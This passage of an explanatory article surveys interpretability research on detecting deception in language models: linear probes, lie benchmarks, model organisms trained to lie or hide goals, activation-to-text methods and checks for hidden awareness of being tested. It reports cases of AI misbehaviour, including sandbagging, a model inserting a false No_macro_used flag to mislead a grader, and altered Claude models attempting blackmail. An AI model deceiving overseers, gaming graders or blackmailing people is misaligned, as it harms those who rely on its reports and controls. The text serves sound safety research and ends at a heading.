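Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to measure how easily a simple classifier can separate categories at each layer of a network. A linear probe has a list of weights w, one for each number in an activation, and an offset b. For a reply whose n tokens have the activations x_1 to x_n, a common version computes

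p = σ((w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n)/n + b),

where w·x is a dot product and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose w = (1, −1), b = −1, and a lie has two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (4, 0). Their dot products with w are 2 and 4, which average 3. Adding b gives 2, so the probe outputs p = σ(2) ≈ 0.88. For an honest reply with activations (1, 1) and (2, 1), p ≈ 0.38. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, to reduce the average penalty over many labelled replies. The penalty is −ln p for a lie and −ln(1 − p) for an honest reply, so these two replies get 0.13 and 0.47.

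Researchers then choose a threshold score above which the probe flags a reply. They often run the probe on ordinary replies and pick the score that only 1% of them exceed. If that score is 0.9, the probe misses the lie that scored 0.88.

A probe can be good at ranking lies above honest replies and still fail to flag them. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 on one kind of lie. At the threshold set in advance, it flagged none of the 139 lies.

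### Information that the model may not use

A probe can also score highly by detecting something other than lying. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on another, such as science. At some layers, the probe achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.000. But every lie followed a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the game, as *Rift* acknowledges.

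Some probes are powerful enough to learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels, which it can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus the second probe's score on the random ones. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.90, selectivity is 0.05, and the high score on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

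A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, so that these probes could learn only position. The real probes outscored the control probes by 0.284 on average in Llama 3.1 8B.

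Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for use by removing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether the model's predictions changed. A probe's accuracy in reading a property did not correlate with how much the model needed that property. Similarly, the probes in *Detection Without Correction* (2026) could detect false answers, but steering with them did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested.

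A probe can detect lying from a by-product of the lie, even if the model never uses that by-product. However, the probe may miss other kinds of lies, because they may not produce the same by-product.

### Detecting strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a linear probe to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*). They paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, cut each statement off five words before its end, and recorded the model's activations on the last five remaining tokens. Casademunt and colleagues later reproduced the probe at layer 22 in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026).

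The tests were quite unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. Another involves sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression, described above, was the best of several methods at distinguishing deceptive replies from unrelated text.

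Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1% on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers. They also cautioned that current probes were not yet robust, as *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes.

The UK AI Security Institute repeated the work and found that the result depended on an apparent mistake in how the threshold was set. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the released code pooled the scores of all tokens and set the threshold at the value that 1% of them exceeded. But the probe judges a whole reply by its average score, and the share of replies above a threshold can differ from the share of tokens. For example, if 98 replies of 100 tokens score 0.1 throughout and two replies of five tokens score 0.9, only 0.1% of the tokens score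 above 0.5, but 2% of the replies do. Correcting the calculation reduced the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

### Other kinds of lie

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on lies that differ in what the model lies about and why. Existing detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used four of these settings to test probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the probes' AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

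| What the model does | Probe trained mainly on simple fabrications | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces the user that it is something it is not, such as human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer when the user has a harmful purpose | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column had an advantage because they read activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. Still, the activations clearly contain information about these lies that the first probe misses. Its score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, which means it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the probe would fix the last row, but it would then do badly on the first row.

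The problem occurs in more than one model. In *The Geometry of Lies*, probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on five others. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. A probe may therefore learn one of many signals, and a different lie may produce others.

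Better training data helps to some extent. Kumar (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 2026) found that changes in writing style disrupted ordinary probes, but training on varied styles brought the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. Yoo and Skapars (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, 2026) had a language model select the components of the activations that seemed to describe deception in general. On an insider-trading test, this closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained on the test itself, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%.

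*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and concluded that developers should match a probe to the deception they expect. Choosing the best single probe raised the average AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best one for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. Matching also requires developers to know in advance how a model might deceive them.

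### Deciding which replies are lies

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, and researchers cannot directly check what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers therefore lack the reliably labelled examples of honesty and deception they need to test a detector. The paper focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

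One difficulty is telling deliberate deception from a learned habit. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may have learned to do so without trying to make Alice believe anything. Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. Told that it was a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president about a security breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. A benchmark would label this reply dishonest and count it as an error if a probe didn't flag it, even though the model might not have been trying to deceive anyone.

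A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, it kept claiming to be Qwen even under questioning, so they think it may have believed this. With less plausible roles, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when asked to stop role-playing.

Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in the *Liars' Bench* setting where the model being tested gives wrong answers to users with harmful purposes. The checker's judgments differed from the labels for 34% of replies marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The checker could be wrong too, but label errors on this scale could hide real differences between detectors.

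### Models trained to lie

To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Some act on a belief about the user's gender but deny having one. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model uses the feminine form and writes in its reasoning that the user is female. When asked directly about the user's gender, it replies that it doesn't know.

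The researchers compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo probe scored 0.85 on models told to lie by a prompt and 0.52 on the model organisms. A new probe, which reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.81 on the prompted models and 0.65 on the model organisms. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning.

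Part of the Apollo probe's drop came from the threshold, since its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe also did no better than chance when a prompt told the model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so training wasn't the only cause of its failures. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

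In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. In most of these, the conversation itself shows that a statement is false. For example, the model gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model says yes. Their largest probes combine information from several layers and many tokens.

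The probes were tested on eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each organism denied having a goal it had been trained to pursue, and also denied goals it didn't have. The probes separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC above 0.9 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that underperforms at maths. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it was truthful and compares the probabilities of answers that admit and deny lying, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. More training data clearly helped the probes, but these results don't show that detecting the lies required a probe.

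The eighth organism promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a false positive rate of 2%. When a free user asked, it caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who asked only as a free user would have missed the goal.

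The probes also monitored AI agents told to carry out a secret task alongside their normal one. On one set of scenarios, the probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The probes also needed far less compute.

### Why most alarms would be false

As the earlier example of an alarm for insecure code showed, most alarms are false when the problem is rare enough. If q is the share of replies that are deceptive, r the share of those that a detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

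rq / (rq + f(1 − q)).

Suppose a detector catches 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the model it monitors deceives in one reply out of 10,000, the detector will raise 10,098 alarms in a million replies, and only 99 of them, or about 1%, will be correct. If half the replies were deceptive, as in many test sets, 99% of the alarms would be correct.

At the lower rate, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be correct. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 honest replies with no false alarms, and those replies would have to resemble the ones in real use. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments. In long agent sessions, their probes raised false alarms unless the follow-up question specifically mentioned a hidden task.

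A second check can remove most false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examines the 10,098 alarms, it flags about 98 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones, so about half the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both detectors wrongly flag the same honest replies, the second check helps much less.

### Probes in commercial models

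Companies have had more success with probes that detect misuse. A security expert can read a prompt and decide whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, without knowing what the model believes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes for cyberattacks in the public versions of Gemini. Experts labelled many of the examples, including harmless questions that resemble requests for help with an attack, such as how a past data breach happened.

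Their threshold takes rarity into account. When they chose it, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They tested on kinds of prompts that differed from those used for training:

| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary short prompt | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
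| Misses a short attack | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses an attack rewritten as a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. If ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 99,990 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which would be 5 here.

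Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone. One version had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested linear probes for detecting requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probes would block 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, the probes were about as robust as language models trained as classifiers. A probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible compared with running the model.

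Testing on a fixed set of jailbreaks doesn't show what happens when attackers adapt. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adjusting their prompts. Developers can also make a probe unreliable by training a model against it, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains.

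## Turning Claude's internal states into words

Researchers have to choose in advance what a probe will look for. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that put an activation into words without that step. The natural language autoencoder, released in May, produces a few short paragraphs about an activation. The Jacobian lens, released in July, lists single words. Anthropic has used both to look for signs that Claude recognises a test without mentioning it. Those readings are hard to check because nobody can observe the recognition directly.

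### One model describes, another rebuilds

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers. Training reduces the loss

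L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the description, R(z) is the reconstructor's output and E stands for an average over many examples. The usual score is the share of variance explained,

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and reconstructions at 0.15 from the originals, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

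The reconstructor learns from the difference between its output and the original activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a good reconstruction. The loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be processing at the end of it. Training on these examples alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

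The two copies could still develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader can't see. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

An older approach trains a model to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and colleagues call such a model an activation oracle. Its training requires questions with known answers, and the wording of a question can suggest a reply. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, simple rewording changed the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An autoencoder produces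 its description without being asked a question, so a description that mentions Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line about grabbing a carrot that earlier researchers had used to study planning in Haiku. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. To find out whether this affected the poem, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations. The researchers took the difference between them, Δ, and used it to steer the model at the line break:

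h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. With α at 0.5 or above, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines became incoherent, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

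Even the successes have a simpler explanation. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the push may just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and steered the model with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. The edit didn't mention any new number, so the push probably changed how the model treated the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

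### How often the descriptions are wrong

A description contains many claims, and an edit tests only the ones it changes. Researchers can check claims about the input text by reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on a range of passages, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and compare them with the passage. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those that named a particular person or thing and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the passage's subject. For example, the description of a passage on the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

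The researchers found two signs that a claim is true. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the damage varied too much to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers look for recurring themes and then try to confirm them by other means.

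An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. One user, writing in English late at night, mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". This made the team suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which would have been convincing evidence even if many of the descriptions had been wrong.

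### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested how much an autoencoder depends on Claude's initial guesses. They used Anthropic's code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the guesses. In one run, every guess ended with a call to destroy Carthage. This sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, presumably because a sentence that never changes doesn't help distinguish one activation from another. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, and that disappeared too. At the end, only two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither praised it.

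The researchers then told Claude to make every guess false.

| Claude's initial guesses | Variance explained after training | Claims that were true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the false guesses scored 0.33, compared with 0.61 for ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap but left nearly every claim false. In the ordinary run, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as the reconstructions improved.

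A reconstructor can do well on false descriptions if they are false in a consistent way. For example, if the verbalizer describes every text about dogs as a recipe and every recipe as a text about dogs, the reconstructor can learn to swap them back. A good reconstruction may also depend mostly on a few true words in the description. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in its false guesses, and an autoencoder that started from only the part of each guess about the last word reached 0.67.

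A good reconstruction therefore shows that a description carries information about the activation, but not that its sentences are true. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder reconstructed activations less well than the one for Qwen, explaining only about 61% of the variance, but far more of its claims were true. Tests with known answers also showed that its descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly, as when accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. The very low truth rates in the Qwen experiment may be due to a small model and a small training set.

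One proposed fix is to reward accuracy. In an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of the specific claims in the descriptions had no support in the text. A new reward also counted the share of names and numbers in the descriptions that appeared in the text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the variance explained hardly changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. The false details had carried useful information, since replacing them with others after training made the reconstructions much worse, but true details could carry it just as well.

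This reward covers only claims that can be checked against the text. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked that way, so a verbalizer could learn to get the names right and still invent the rest. Accurate names might even make the invented parts more convincing.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens doesn't need a second model to write descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present it as an improvement on the logit lens, which skips the layers in between. Those layers change which directions stand for which concepts, so the logit lens often produces nonsense in early layers. The Jacobian lens first estimates the average effect of the remaining layers:

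J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Each entry in the table J_ℓ measures how much, on average, a small change to one number in the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes one number in the final stream at the same or a later position t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. The second formula multiplies the activation by this table, rescales the result, and uses the model's weights W_U to give every token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

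Suppose the first number in the final layer stands for "spider" and the second for "legs". On average, the layers between an earlier activation and the final layer swap the two numbers and double the one that ends up first. For an activation of (1, 4), the logit lens gives "legs" the higher score. The Jacobian lens calculates (2 × 4, 1) = (8, 1), so it gives "spider" the higher score. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens can find words that the model may not write until several tokens later.

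*J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, the lens's list of words shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed mostly generic continuations such as "been" and "not" in the earlier layers, and "spider" only near the end.

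### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

The lens gives each token a direction, which researchers can use to change the model's activations. To swap "spider" for "ant", they calculate how much of the activation lies along each direction and exchange the amounts. If the activation has 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it ends up with 1 and 5, and everything else stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues did this while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

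Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this one, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5, and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the hidden step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", and the swap were just changing the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same layers.

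Success also depended on the subject. Swapping one country for another changed facts such as the capital or the language in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping number words never worked at normal strength. Either the lens has poor directions for numbers, or the model handles small numbers in some other way.

### What the lens can miss

Some information affects a model's output without passing through the directions that the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

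In another experiment, no numbers appeared in the lens when the model continued a text and broke its lines at the right width, but they did appear when it had to report the length of a line. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might also fail to appear in the lens if the model had practised it enough.

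The lens can also show only concepts that fit into one token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. The list doesn't show how its words relate, so "user", "model" and "lie" would not tell a reader who is lying to whom. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some readings from later layers make no sense either.

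Neel Nanda tested the lens independently for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert responses that Anthropic invited. On Qwen3.6-27B, he and two collaborators reproduced several results, including those on translation, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. He thinks mistakes in their setup or a less capable model could explain the failures. In their test of factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the test did not show that Qwen reasons in stages.

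Nanda considers the lens more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. One example that impressed him came from an audit in which Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results without saying why. The lens listed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" for those results. Nanda writes that on first reading he would not have thought that the model suspected a prompt injection. An auditor could then test that explanation, for example by making the search results more believable.

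### Signs that Claude recognises a test

Claude can recognise a test without mentioning it, as the UK AI Security Institute found with Opus. Researchers who read only Claude's replies may therefore overestimate how well it would behave in real use.

One of Anthropic's tests measures whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is having an affair and is about to have Claude replaced. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning didn't mention a test. But the autoencoder's descriptions included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

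To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript's replies and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. The table combines their result for Claude Code with rates from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

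| What Opus 4.6 was doing | How often the descriptions showed awareness |
|---|---|
| Solving problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding for Anthropic's own staff in Claude Code | 4% |
| Talking to users on Claude.ai who had agreed to share their data | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never mentioned being tested. The descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test more than 5% of the time on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten Claude never openly mentioned it. The 4% rate for Claude Code came from two of 50 sessions, both about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic of conversation rather than a suspicion of being tested.

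The percentages depend on how many tokens researchers sample from each transcript. If a description wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, sampling 50 tokens would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, and sampling ten would wrongly flag about 1%. Comparisons between settings are more informative than any single rate. The percentages also don't measure how strongly Claude suspects a test.

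The method also misses some cases where the model recognizes a test. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6's own text mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did. Random sampling often skipped the sentence where Opus mentioned the test, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside that sentence didn't show awareness. Sampling more tokens would take a lot of compute, since describing each one takes about 500 tokens of text. The Jacobian lens, by comparison, needs only one extra multiplication per layer.

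The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, describes a related case. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which run a stored series of commands. It used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used, set to True. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The variable is plainly false, but the claim that the model meant to deceive a grader is an inference from the descriptions.

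### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not compare their readings with what Opus 4.6 really believed about being tested. They could change things that should make the belief stronger or weaker, and see whether the readings changed as expected. They did this in three ways:

- They compared tests with real conversations.
- They steered the model towards or away from awareness. The direction came from the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt.
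- They rewrote test prompts to look like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated these checks with the Jacobian lens. They measured how strongly it indicated the words "fictional" and "simulation", compared with 100 unrelated words.

| Check | Autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
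|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% in Claude Code | 12 of 16 tests scored above Claude Code sessions, and 10 scored above Claude.ai conversations |
| Steering | Awareness rose and fell as expected on all six tests | Awareness rose and fell as expected on all six tests |
| More realistic prompts | Awareness was equal or lower on all 11 tests, but some differences could be chance | Awareness was lower on all 11 tests, and eight of the differences were statistically significant |

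A program that recognised exam questions by their format could pass the first and last checks without any access to Claude's activations. It would have more trouble with the steering check, because the prompt stays the same. But steering is weak evidence on its own, because a method might detect the added direction even if Claude normally recognises tests in some other way, and steering can also change the reply from which researchers take the readings. Passing all three checks is stronger evidence that a method reads Claude's internal states, but none of the checks measures how often the method is right about a single transcript.

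The two methods also partly agree. In transcripts from audits of Opus 4.6, the lens separated places where the autoencoder indicated awareness from places where it didn't with an AUROC of 0.853. Nanda thinks this supports both methods somewhat, but he expects some of the agreement to arise because both depend on how the model represents words. If so, they could also make the same mistakes. If the lens indicated awareness during a test, he would become moderately more confident that the model had recognised the test.

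The methods gave different results for the late-night message that Opus answered in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions included something specifically Russian before the word "vodka", but the lens's output did not. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Opus still replied in Russian, which suggests that the descriptions were right and the lens missed something.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on simply asking Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test. With the whole transcript in view, the model might work out that it was a test even if it had not recognised this at the time. It might also answer dishonestly, which is most likely in the models that auditors worry about most.

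### Suppressing the awareness

If recognising a test makes Claude behave better, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse. During the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers steered the model away from awareness of being tested on nine alignment tests. On six, the model had shown almost no awareness to suppress. On the other three, awareness fell steadily as the steering got stronger, both in the descriptions of the model's internal states and in its open mentions of a test. These measurements confirm that the steering reduced awareness, but they don't show how it affected the model's behaviour.

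Gurnee and colleagues measured Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in a version of the blackmail test. Early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, then ran the test 180 times.

| | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
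| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. It did not depend on this entirely, since the altered model still declined to use blackmail in 93% of runs, usually because it reasoned that doing so was wrong.

Nanda points out that removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. The intervention may therefore have worked by keeping certain words out of the reasoning, without changing what the model had recognised. Researchers could test this by blocking the same words in the output while leaving the activations alone. If blackmail became equally common, the original result would be little evidence of silent awareness. Nanda still expects some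 real effect, because the unchanged model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

Either way, the 13 attempts show that a perfect score on this test did not rule out blackmail under slightly different internal conditions. They don't show how often blackmail would happen in real use, because a model with 28 directions removed may behave differently from an unaltered model that takes the situation to be real.

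## Finding a goal planted in a model on purpose

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it. Because the first team knows the answer, it can judge whether an audit succeeded. Researchers can't check a reading of what Claude suspects about a test in this way, because they don't know the right answer.

### A model that exploits its reward model

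Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores replies. The language model learns to write replies that score highly, so it can learn to exploit any bias in the scoring. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit such biases deliberately and to hide that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained in two stages. The first stage trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They included a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. If the model also acts on one of the other five, which it was not trained to do,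 it has probably learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

To win, the auditor has to discover that the model's odd habits all exploit known errors in reward models. Noticing a single habit, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, is not enough.

Four teams of researchers tried to find the goal planted in a model, and three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams searched the training data, inspected SAE features and used prompts designed to make the model reveal its goal. Four results are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

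### AI agents as auditors

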